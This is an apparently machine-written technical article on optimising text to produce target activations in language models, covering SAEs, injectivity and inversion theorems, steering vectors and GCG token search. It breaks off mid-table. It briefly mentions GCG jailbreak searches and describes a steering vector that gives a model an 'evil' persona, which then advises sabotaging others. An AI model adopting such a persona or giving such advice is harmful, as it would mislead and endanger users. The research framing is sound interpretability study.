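# Text optimised to produce a target activation in a language model: why it stops being language and what it still reveals

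## What it means to search for a text that produces a given activation

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers try to connect with things people can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a particular bridge. Researchers usually start with a text and compute its activations. They can also work in reverse, choosing an activation, or some property of one, and having a computer search for a text that produces it. The search often ends on a string nobody would write, full of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of several languages, though a reader may still spot a word or two that fits the target. How much a researcher can learn from such a string depends a good deal on exactly what the search optimised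 for.

### From a sentence to an activation

*Transformer Explainer* by Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) uses the fragment "Data visualization empowers" as an example. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, first splits this text into four tokens, "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary, and each is a whole word or a piece of one. The smallest version of GPT-2 stores an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. It looks up the four embeddings, adds numbers that encode each token's position, and passes the result through twelve layers.

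In every layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then processes the numbers at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the numbers already there instead of replacing them. This running total is the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory for all the layers. At the start, the stream at "powers" encodes little more than that token. A few layers later, it can also reflect that "em" came before, making the word "empowers", and that the verb's subject is data visualization. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

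An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, such as the 768 numbers at "powers" after layer six. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so those numbers depend only on the four tokens up to that point. Replacing "Data" with "Music" changes the numbers at "powers", even though that token stays the same.

A single number in the activation (often called a neuron) rarely stands for anything a person could name. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has more features to encode than dimensions, so it spreads each feature over many numbers, as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is itself a list of 768 numbers, $v$, and the size of an activation $h$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot h$, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry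 by entry and adding the results. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to each other, so an activation that is large along one direction will also have a small nonzero dot product with others.

To find directions worth naming, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It expands an activation into a much longer list $f$, with tens of thousands or even millions of entries, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

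$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training penalises the network for using many entries at once, so any given text activates only a few. Each entry of $f$ is an SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Grindrod recounts that Anthropic researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude, and that Claude talked only about the bridge when they pushed its activations along that latent's direction. Other latents are much harder to name, and any name is a guess about what the inputs that activate the latent most strongly have in common.

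### Three objectives

Write $t$ for a candidate text and $h(t)$ for the activation it produces at the chosen layer and position. The most demanding thing to ask for is a match with a whole target activation $h^*$:

$$\min_t \; \lVert h(t) - h^* \rVert^2$$

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use this objective on the last layer of GPT-2, one token position at a time, and divide the squared distance by the number of entries. A score of zero means all 768 entries match. If the target came from a real text, at least that text scores zero, but if a researcher edited the target or made it up, there may be no string that does.

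A search can also ask for as much as possible of one thing:

$$\max_t \; v \cdot h(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_t \; f_i(h(t))$$

The left-hand version uses an arbitrary direction, and the right-hand version uses the $i$-th latent of an SAE. This objective constrains one number and leaves the other 767 dimensions free. It also sets no target value, since a higher activation always scores better, whether or not any sensible text could reach it. Researchers therefore compare the result with activations on real text. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a method for finding such strings, divides the activation of the optimised string by the highest activation recorded for that latent in a text dataset. A ratio above 1 means that the string activates the latent more strongly than any recorded passage.

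The remaining objective ignores the inside of the model and looks only at what comes out. Given an original prompt $p^*$, the search looks for another prompt $p$ after which the model would write much the same things:

$$\min_p \; \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid p^*) \,\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid p)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, draw 100 responses from the model under the original prompt and search for the $p$ that makes those responses most probable. For "Describe the star formation process.", they found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. A sensible paraphrase from GPT-4, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a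 divergence of 16.3, so by this measure the garbled string was much closer to the original.

Each objective has its own literature. Theorems on whether two texts can share an activation, and experiments that recover a hidden prompt, concern whole-activation matching. Studies in which people rate strings optimised for individual features concern maximisation. Most of the work that analyses garbled prompts concerns outputs, either in the KL form or in a looser form where a prompt scores well if the model gives the wanted answer. The looser form includes searches for jailbreaks with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps one token at a time. Natural language autoencoders, which according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* turn activations into readable descriptions, also start from a whole activation, but a second network has to rebuild the activation from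 the text, and the original model need not produce it when reading that text.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, give a concrete reason not to transfer findings from one of these to another. They took factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to, and compared prompts written by people with five-token prompts found by a search, in two versions of the model OPT. One of the prompts found by the search reads "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". They measured how much the units activated by two prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds.

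They also report that, among human-written prompts, pairs that shared more units agreed more often in their answers (a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66). For pairs of one human-written prompt and one machine-made token prompt, the correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger. So a string can reproduce a prompt's answers while the model's internal processing is quite different. These are small models by current standards, the overlap between the two kinds of prompt was somewhat higher in the larger one, and the search was for correct answers rather than a particular prompt's outputs. Still, anyone who argues that the same output implies the same activation has to show it for the case at hand.

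### From images to text

The idea of searching for inputs comes from image models. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, trace it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The method, called feature visualisation, starts with a random image, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, and repeats. The resulting pictures showed, for instance, that some neurons respond to stripes or to particular textures.

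The procedure is hard to apply to text because tokens can't be changed gradually. A pixel can shift from green to red through intermediate colours, but no token lies halfway between the words "green" and "red". The obvious workaround is to adjust the embeddings, which are numbers and so can change gradually, and look up the nearest real token at the end. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this and found that the optimised vectors ended up far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest one, where 1 would mean the same direction.

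Baeumel and colleagues later showed how much this matters by optimising inputs for 924 neurons in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, without requiring the result to be a word. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, which they found by trying the entire vocabulary, averaged 1.3, so the strongest inputs do not correspond to any single word. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

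Poerner and colleagues had more success with the Gumbel-softmax trick, in which each position holds a blend of the whole vocabulary instead of a single token, with weights that add up to one. The search adjusts the weights, with some random noise, while slowly lowering a "temperature" setting so that each blend concentrates on a single word. Their small model was a pair of recurrent networks trained on about 566,000 image captions, one to predict the next word and one to predict what the picture looks like. For one neuron in the picture network, the best five words from existing captions were "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64.5. (The misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary.) Across the neurons they tested, the method reliably found higher activations than a search through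 the captions.

The trick did not carry over well to a larger model. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) applied it to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, starting from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron strongly, but they could not consistently match the starting activation. Even when they made the task easier by changing only one word, the search sometimes failed. They could see why in one run, where the best word for that neuron and sentence was "hands", but the blend gave it very little weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search dropped "hands", leaving only three word endings that hardly activated the neuron. They also found a neuron that responded to "for" but not to the words closest to it in embedding space, so a gradient would give the search little guidance towards "for".

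Bäuerle and Wexler then used the same technique with a different objective. They saved the activations of an entire layer for one sentence, started again from a random sentence of the same length, and minimised the difference. This worked comparatively well, and best in the early layers. In some layers "duties", "include" and "sites" came back as "interests", "reflect" and "venues", while commas and words like "and" turned into seemingly random tokens. They tested only one sentence across the layers, and describe their results as neither fully reproducible nor predictable. Still, a whole layer's activations clearly gave the search far more information than a single neuron did. Later methods mostly test real tokens directly instead of using blends of tokens.

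### Why not just read real examples

An easier way to find out what a feature responds to is to run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists these dataset examples alongside feature visualisation as one of the traditional approaches, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the dataset search as standard. The passages are real language, and a single pass over the text covers thousands of features, whereas a search for strings has to start again for each feature.

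A dataset contains only what people happened to write. If a neuron's top passages are all grammatical, the neuron may track grammar, or the corpus may just have no ungrammatical passages, as Poerner and colleagues pointed out early on. One of their neurons predicted the word "race". Its best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing. The optimised string, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", suggests motorbikes as well. Baeumel and colleagues cite a worse case, an "interpretability illusion" in BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021, in which neurons that seemed to encode a clear concept in one dataset seemed to encode an unrelated one in the next.

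Synthetic strings can separate things that always occur together in the corpus, such as a subject and the language people discuss it in. They can also reveal rare triggers. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases. Their search method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which also rewards fluent text, found that the neuron responds to the typo "exmaple" as well. Finding that in a corpus would mean scanning a great deal of text.

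Higher activations are a weaker reason to use synthetic strings than they seem. Thompson and colleagues also ran their search on random directions and compared it with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large training corpus. The search found clearly higher activations when any string was allowed, but the scan found slightly higher ones when they kept only strings about as predictable as real text. The input that activates a feature most strongly may also be a poor guide to what the feature usually does, which is a problem for dataset examples too.

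### Measuring how odd a string is

"About as predictable as real text" has a precise meaning. A language model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it, and the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the text's cross-entropy:

$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{H}$. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. The average of these is the cross-entropy $H$, 2.30, so the perplexity is $e^{2.30}$, or 10. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with one a thousand times less likely, at 0.00002, raises the cross-entropy to 4.61 and the perplexity to 100. In a twelve-token text, the same replacement would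 less than double the perplexity, because the change is averaged over twelve tokens instead of three.

Thompson and colleagues found that twelve-token slices of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under Pythia-12B, a perplexity of about 40, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below roughly 400, as normal. Such cut-offs do not transfer well between models and kinds of text. The human-written prompts in Kervadec and colleagues' study had an average perplexity of 600 under the smaller OPT model, above this cut-off, presumably because they are short and open with names like "Lavoisier Island". The machine-made prompts averaged about 41,000.

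Many searches include a fluency penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the cross-entropy from the score, to try to produce strings that people can read. But predictable, grammatical and intelligible are different properties. One of Thompson and colleagues' results, "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", has a perplexity of 85 and reads like a fragment of ordinary prose, yet it gives a reader no idea what the neuron behind it responds to. When they searched for a prompt that would make the model say "dog", while banning the word itself, one result had a perplexity of nearly 19,000 and almost no grammar, but it began with the word "canine", a clear clue to the target.

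### What a reader recovers, and what else would have worked

That "canine" is an example of thematic signal, which is information about the topic or pattern behind the target that a reader can get from the string. It comes in degrees. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters score strings from 1 to 5, and their scale condenses into four grades. Strings in the lowest grade show no pattern at all. Strings in the second are in the right general area, so a reader can tell only roughly what the subject is. Strings in the third have a recognisable pattern, but a reader would not find it without knowing what to look for. In the highest grade, the pattern is obvious from the string alone, even if it appears in a different language from the real examples, a case Cardoso and colleagues score separately as a 4.

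Poerner and colleagues' strings illustrate the range, though they come from a much simpler model. The calzone and pizzas need no explanation. "Logging jeep watch through cracked" suggests vehicles, and perhaps damage; the neuron predicts "windshield". "Fest stares stares to their" seems meaningless until one learns that the neuron predicts "left", which completes the phrase "to their left". That last pattern is much easier to find for a rater who already knows the answer, and the raters in Cardoso and colleagues' study were given an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples. Their scores therefore measure how well people recognise a pattern, which is easier than discovering it. Agreement between the raters was decent but far from perfect, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

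Even when the text a search finds has an obvious theme, unrelated text may produce the same activation. Exploitability is the extent to which inputs unrelated to a target's usual meaning can also produce it. It varies with the target and with how strong an activation the search aims for. For the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues report that activations above 5 almost always came from phrases to do with examples, while many other prompts could produce activations up to 5. A search that stopped at 4 might therefore have returned text that had nothing to do with examples.

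The same string can also show what theme the target responds to and exploit how the target works. One of the strongest inputs for that neuron ended in "example f.ie.", which no one would write. Its theme is clear, but Thompson and colleagues suspect that it works by setting off several detectors at once, including one for "example" and one for "i.e.".

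## Which activations any text can produce: the theorems and their tests

Two different texts almost never produce the same activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for GPT-2 and most later language models. So if a researcher searches for a text that exactly matches the activation of a real sentence, that sentence is the only possible answer. Yet such searches often return nonsense. In one of the paper's tests on GPT-2, a gradient-based search took an average of 1.7 hours per 20-token prompt and recovered none of them, while the paper's own algorithm recovered all of them, taking about half a minute each.

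Part of the explanation is that the only text that produces an activation can still be hard to find. But for many of the activations researchers search for, no text produces them exactly, and when a search ends at a near match, there is no particular reason for that match to be a sentence.

### Why texts do not collide

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Here the function takes a text and returns the last layer's activation at the final token, the only position that can draw on the whole text. Parts of a transformer discard information, so this function might not be injective. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so a list and its double come out the same. But different texts need not produce the same activation, because a text can only contain tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and their embeddings are a few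 scattered points among all the lists of numbers the model could process.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The model's components must be real-analytic functions, its initial parameters must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must take finitely many steps of gradient descent. A real-analytic function equals its own Taylor series near every point, so if it is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. ReLU, which older networks commonly apply inside their layers, is not real-analytic, since it is zero for every negative number but not for positive ones. Its smoother successors GELU and SiLU are. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic functions in its place.

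To follow the proof, take two different texts, $s$ and $s'$, and treat the model's parameters $\theta$ as the variable. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the activation that $s$ produces under those parameters, the squared distance between the two activations is

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The texts collide exactly where $D$ is zero. Since $D$ combines analytic parts, it is analytic, so it is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

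One parameter setting that gives the two texts different activations is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the texts end in different tokens, we can switch off all the layers, so that the activation is just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the texts differ only earlier on, we can set an attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the final position. There are finitely many texts within the model's maximum length, and therefore finitely many pairs, so the collision sets of all the pairs together still have zero volume.

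Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in this set. The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, because each step of gradient descent is also an analytic map. Outside another set of zero volume, the step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

"Almost surely" in the theorem means with probability one over the random choice of initial parameters. Giving two tokens identical embeddings creates an exception. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to every layer, but noted that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

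### Rounding, and how far apart texts are

The proof also assumes numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers round. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model cannot distinguish numbers closer than $\varepsilon$, and its input vectors have $d$ entries and a maximum size $r$, then it can distinguish at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ prompts of $m$ vectors. The paper uses this result to bound how many different outputs a model can generate.

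The same kind of counting applies to activations. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, and there are about $10^{4814}$ token sequences of that length. An activation of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{12288}$ values, or about $10^{3699}$, so some texts must share an activation at that precision. With 32 bits per number, there are more possible activations than texts, and counting no longer proves that any texts share one.

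Almost all of these sequences are long strings of random tokens, so the forced collisions may never matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared all of the pairs, about five billion, among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and found no collisions. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

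The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, typically two copies of the same Python snippet with a few extra line breaks at the end of one. So among texts people have written, very similar activations seem to mean very similar texts. But a search for a target activation also tries strings nobody would write, and picks them because their activations are close to the target. The 100,000 prompts included no such strings, so the test doesn't show whether an unrelated jumble of tokens could come closer to a sentence's activation than a near-duplicate does.

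Injectivity doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between activations either. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that certain distinct sequences can have arbitrarily close last-token activations, and found that low-precision arithmetic worsens the problem. According to von Strauss, if $m$ is the smallest distance between any two activations in a set of texts, the activations stay distinct as long as each moves by less than $m/2$. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, while rounding them to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

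Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations can still vary finely, so the two results don't conflict.

One of their experiments also bears on the difference between matching an activation and matching an output. They took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same sentence about a quick brown fox, cut off just before "dog". The next word was "dog" every time, yet no two of the last-layer activations in Llama-3.1-8B were closer than 6.2, ten times the smallest distance among the ordinary prompts. Any of these texts would therefore satisfy a search for the output "dog", but only one should satisfy a search for a given one of the activations.

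### Reading a text back one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one text could have produced a given activation, but it doesn't provide a way to find that text. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the text from left to right. The algorithm needs access to the model and to the activations at every position in one layer.

Suppose the hidden text is the four-token fragment "Data visualization empowers". Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt tries one token after another in the first position until "Data" produces the same activation as the hidden text. It then keeps "Data" fixed, finds the second token the same way, and repeats this for the remaining positions.

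In the worst case, SipIt has to try the whole vocabulary at each position. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$, that is $T \times |V|$ tests, or about 200,000 for this four-token example. Testing every possible four-token text would take about $6 \times 10^{18}$ tests. SipIt usually needs far fewer than the worst case because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per position on average. When it tried tokens in random order, recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 took over an hour.

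SipIt can work with inexact activations by accepting any token whose activation is within a small distance of the observed one. It recovers the right text if the error at each position is less than half the gap between the activations of the two closest candidate tokens there. An approximate match is safe here because the algorithm compares only single tokens after a known beginning. A search over whole texts has vastly more candidates, and the gap between the closest two could be much smaller.

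Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SipIt on 50 strings of 100 random tokens. It recovered all of them, and was faster on average than on real sentences. Exact inversion therefore does not favour natural language, because the only correct answer is the original text, even if that text is gibberish.

The activation at the last position alone still determines the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering it to future work. The search is harder because it can no longer confirm each token before moving on to the next. A candidate with three of four tokens right may be no closer to the target than one with all four wrong.

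### Activations that no text produces

Researchers also search for text to match target activations that no text produced. They may have made the target by adding a direction to an existing activation, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. This is called activation steering, and the list of numbers they add is a steering vector. Models often respond sensibly to steering, so it is natural to ask what text would have put them in the same state.

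A steering vector $v$ with strength $\lambda$ moves the activation of a text $t$ from $h(t)$ to $h(t) + \lambda v$. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no other text has exactly the steered activation. One could number all possible texts, so the activations that texts produce are a countable set of points. Mishra et al. call the rest of the space holes.

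If $v$ is random, adding it to one text's activation has no chance of producing exactly another text's activation, because the activations that texts can produce form a countable set. The formal proof reuses Nikolaou and colleagues' argument, replacing $D$ with the distance between the steered activation and the other text's activation.

In practice, researchers usually build a steering vector from prompts rather than choosing it at random. They collect prompts that bring out some trait and prompts that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The zero-set argument also applies to this difference-of-means vector, even though the vector depends on the same parameters as the activations and might therefore be coordinated with them. The vector is an analytic function of those parameters, so the argument needs only one parameter setting where no text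 produces the steered activation.

To construct that setting, Mishra and colleagues assume that the prompts in the two groups vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a group. They regard this as true of any practical collection, but it often isn't strictly true, because prompts to a chat model all begin and end with the same markers. A slightly different construction would probably avoid this problem.

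The remaining case is a vector chosen to cause a collision. This is easy at one position, where $v$ can be the difference between two texts' activations. But the same vector also applies at the next position, where the steered activation almost surely differs from the other text's. So in this contrived case, a search for a single position's activation can have an exact solution, but a search for the whole steered sequence has none.

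The layers themselves are not what stands in the way. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a transformer of the usual design can reach any activation if one can choose its input vectors freely. In this design, a layer computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is layer normalisation. To produce a target $y$, the layer needs an input that satisfies

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

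Normalised lists have bounded size, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such continuous map sends at least one point to itself, and that point solves the equation. The same reasoning applies to the layer below, and so on down to the input.

Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this with GPT-2 by finding input vectors for which the last layer decodes into a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published six years after the model's release. They note that the result does not carry over to ordinary prompts, because a prompt can only supply the vectors that belong to tokens.

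### Trying to invert a steered activation

Mishra and colleagues tested their theorem on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used two steering vectors, one that controls whether the model refuses requests and one that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They first ran SipIt on the unsteered activations and recovered the prompts. (Running many candidates at once introduces small numerical differences, so they counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the runner-up's.) When they ran it on the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

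One of the persona prompts is "How would you advise someone who wants to get ahead in their career quickly?" Without steering, Llama recommends clear goals, strong skills and a good network. With the persona vector, it advises against wasting time on mediocre people or hesitating to sabotage others. No token produced the steered activation, so Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position. These tokens spelled out the original question exactly, and the model answered it normally. The nearest tokens also matched the original prompt in most other cases, and came close in the rest.

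SipIt's failure at the first token is strong evidence that no text can produce the activation at that position, because only one token can influence it and SipIt tried every possible token. A longer text might still produce the same activation at a later position, and ruling that out depends on the theorem, not the experiment.

There is a simple geometric reason why the nearest text was the original one. At the layer where the vector is added, the squared distance from the target to the activation of some other text $t'$ is

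$$\lVert h(t) + \lambda v - h(t') \rVert^2 = \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert h(t') - h(t) \rVert^2 - 2\lambda\, v \cdot \big(h(t') - h(t)\big)$$

For the original text, the last two terms are zero. Another text can be closer to the target only if its activation is far enough along $v$ from $h(t)$ to offset its distance from $h(t)$. Suppose that $v$ has length 1 and that another text's activation is at distance 5 from $h(t)$ and larger by 1 along $v$. The last two terms are then $25 - 2\lambda$, so this text is closer than the original only when $\lambda$ is above 12.5.

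With a weak edit, the best approximate match tends to be the original text. As $\lambda$ grows, the last term dominates, and matching the edited activation becomes a search for the text with the largest activation along $v$. Mishra and colleagues did not see this, even at high edit strengths. But they only replaced tokens one at a time in a prompt of fixed length, and a search over whole texts would have many more ways to increase the activation along $v$.

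### How close a text can come

All of these theorems concern exact equality. Even if no text produces a steered activation exactly, some text might produce an activation so close that the difference doesn't matter. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether such text exists and how rounding affects the theorem, although their experiment gave similar results on a version of Llama with 4-bit rounding. Every practical search accepts an approximate match, so whether a close match exists matters more for interpreting optimised strings than the question they settled, whether an exact one does.

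The limited evidence suggests that ordinary prompts don't come very close to a steered state. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each token of the response. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the activations shifted strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, so a prompt that brings out the same trait may approximate the steered activations at some tokens but not at others. In one of Mishra and colleagues' smaller experiments, a Llama model copied a steered answer word for word as instructed, but its activations at those words did not match the steered ones. Neither experiment included a search for the text that comes closest, so a search might find a closer match in a string nobody would think of writing.

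It might also do better with a string unrelated to the original. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this point about inversion in general. Language models are invertible for suitably restricted inputs, but an arbitrary input generated to approximate a model's output need not resemble the original at all.

The text a search can find therefore depends on its target. If the target is a whole activation from a real sentence, that sentence is an exact solution and, at sufficient precision, almost surely the only one. A search that returns nonsense has then stopped early, at a string whose activation is only close to the target. If the target is a steered activation, almost surely no text produces it exactly, and the same is probably true of most averages of activations. The search can then return only approximations, and the theorems do not show whether the best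 of them is a sentence.

A search along a single direction, by contrast, constrains only one number, so many texts can give the same result. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token texts, so on average nearly 40,000 of these texts share each value. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most texts, so they share a value even without rounding. High values are rarer, but an enormous number of texts can still exceed a given threshold, and a search that requires only this does not favour the ones that are sentences.

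## How the search leaves natural language behind

Sentences are rare among possible strings, and an objective such as a latent's activation doesn't reward a string for being one. But searches end in gibberish even when a sentence would get the best possible score, so the way they move from string to string must also matter.

### How rare fluent strings are

Thompson and colleagues worked with 12-token strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{12}$ such strings, or about $2.4 \times 10^{56}$. A 12-token string with a cross-entropy of $H$ has probability $e^{-12H}$ under the language model. The probabilities of all the strings add up to one, so at most $e^{12H}$ strings can have a cross-entropy of $H$ or lower. This limit is about $2 \times 10^{19}$ strings for the Pile's average cross-entropy of 3.7, and about $6 \times 10^{30}$ for 5.9, which is two standard deviations higher.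 Even if every string at or below 5.9 counts as fluent, a string picked at random has at most one chance in $4 \times 10^{25}$ of being fluent.

This alone doesn't mean that a search will end in garble, because a search is not a random draw. What matters is how often strings of each kind score highly. If there are $N_g$ garbled and $N_f$ fluent strings, and shares $q_g$ and $q_f$ of them pass some threshold, then

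$$\frac{\text{garbled strings that pass}}{\text{fluent strings that pass}} = \frac{N_g}{N_f} \times \frac{q_g}{q_f}$$

The first factor is at least $4 \times 10^{25}$, so most of the strings that pass are fluent only if a fluent string is at least that many times more likely to pass than a non-fluent one.

For some targets, almost none of the strings that produce the activation are fluent. Suppose a latent responds to one particular token in the last position, whatever comes before it. About $5 \times 10^{51}$ strings then activate it, and at most $6 \times 10^{30}$ of them are fluent. For other targets, the number of garbled strings doesn't matter. If the target is the whole activation of a real sentence, only that sentence produces it.

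Most features lie in between, and the evidence on them is thin. For 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues measured how strongly 1,024 random strings aligned with the direction. They give 7.5 standard deviations above the mean as an example of a value that random sampling would practically never find. On a bell curve, a value that high comes up about once in 30 trillion draws (they say one trillion, which is too low). Even at that rate, about $8 \times 10^{42}$ strings would reach it, a trillion times as many as there are fluent strings. This estimate assumes that the bell curve holds that far out, which 1,024 samples cannot show. Their scan of the Pile doesn't help much either, because it covered about 8,000 times as much text as the random sample, so the rates for Pile text and random strings can't be compared fairly.

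When the string is a single token, one can try every token. The blog post *Language Model Features* does this for the smallest GPT-2, which takes about two seconds per run. For the first four neurons, the tokens with the highest activation in blocks 2, 4 and 8 were "ItemTracker", "watched", "Peb" and "(@". Only one of these is an English word. Because every token was tried, these odd results can't be explained by a search getting stuck. The test is tiny, but it suggests that better search algorithms alone would not always produce natural language.

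### Swapping one token at a time

In other cases, the search algorithm seems to cause the garbling. Melamed and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the same outputs as an original prompt. The original had a divergence of zero, the lowest possible, but their searches still ended on garbled strings with divergences well above zero.

They used GCG, which most later methods build on. It starts from some string, often a random one, and needs to know which replacements are worth trying. For 12 positions and 50,000 tokens there are about 600,000 possible swaps, too many to test one by one at every step. Cardoso and colleagues explain the shortcut. A model normally looks up the embedding of each token, but one can also write the token as a one-hot vector, a list with a one at that token's place and zeros everywhere else, and multiply it by the embedding matrix $W_E$. The result is the same,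 and a multiplication has a gradient. If $f$ is the activation to maximise and $e_i$ the embedding at position $i$, the gradient for token $v$ is

$$g_{i,v} = W_E[v] \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Replacing token $u$ with $v$ at position $i$ should change the activation by roughly $g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$. One backward pass gives these estimates for every token at every position.

In Cardoso and colleagues' setup, GCG shortlists the 512 tokens with the best gradients at each position. It then makes 32 candidate strings, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the one with the highest activation. It stops after 50 rounds.

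This example of a single swap uses made-up numbers and two-dimensional embeddings. The text is "We walked across the field", and the latent responds to bridges. The latent's activation is 2.0, and its gradient with respect to the embedding of "field" is (0.5, 2.0). The search happens to draw three replacements for "field", including "ponte", the Italian word for bridge.

| Token | Embedding | Embedding · gradient | Estimated change | Activation when tested |
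|---|---|---|---|---|
| field | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.5 | – | 2.0 |
| river | (0.6, 0.9) | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.1 |
| bridge | (0.8, 1.2) | 2.8 | +2.3 | 3.1 |
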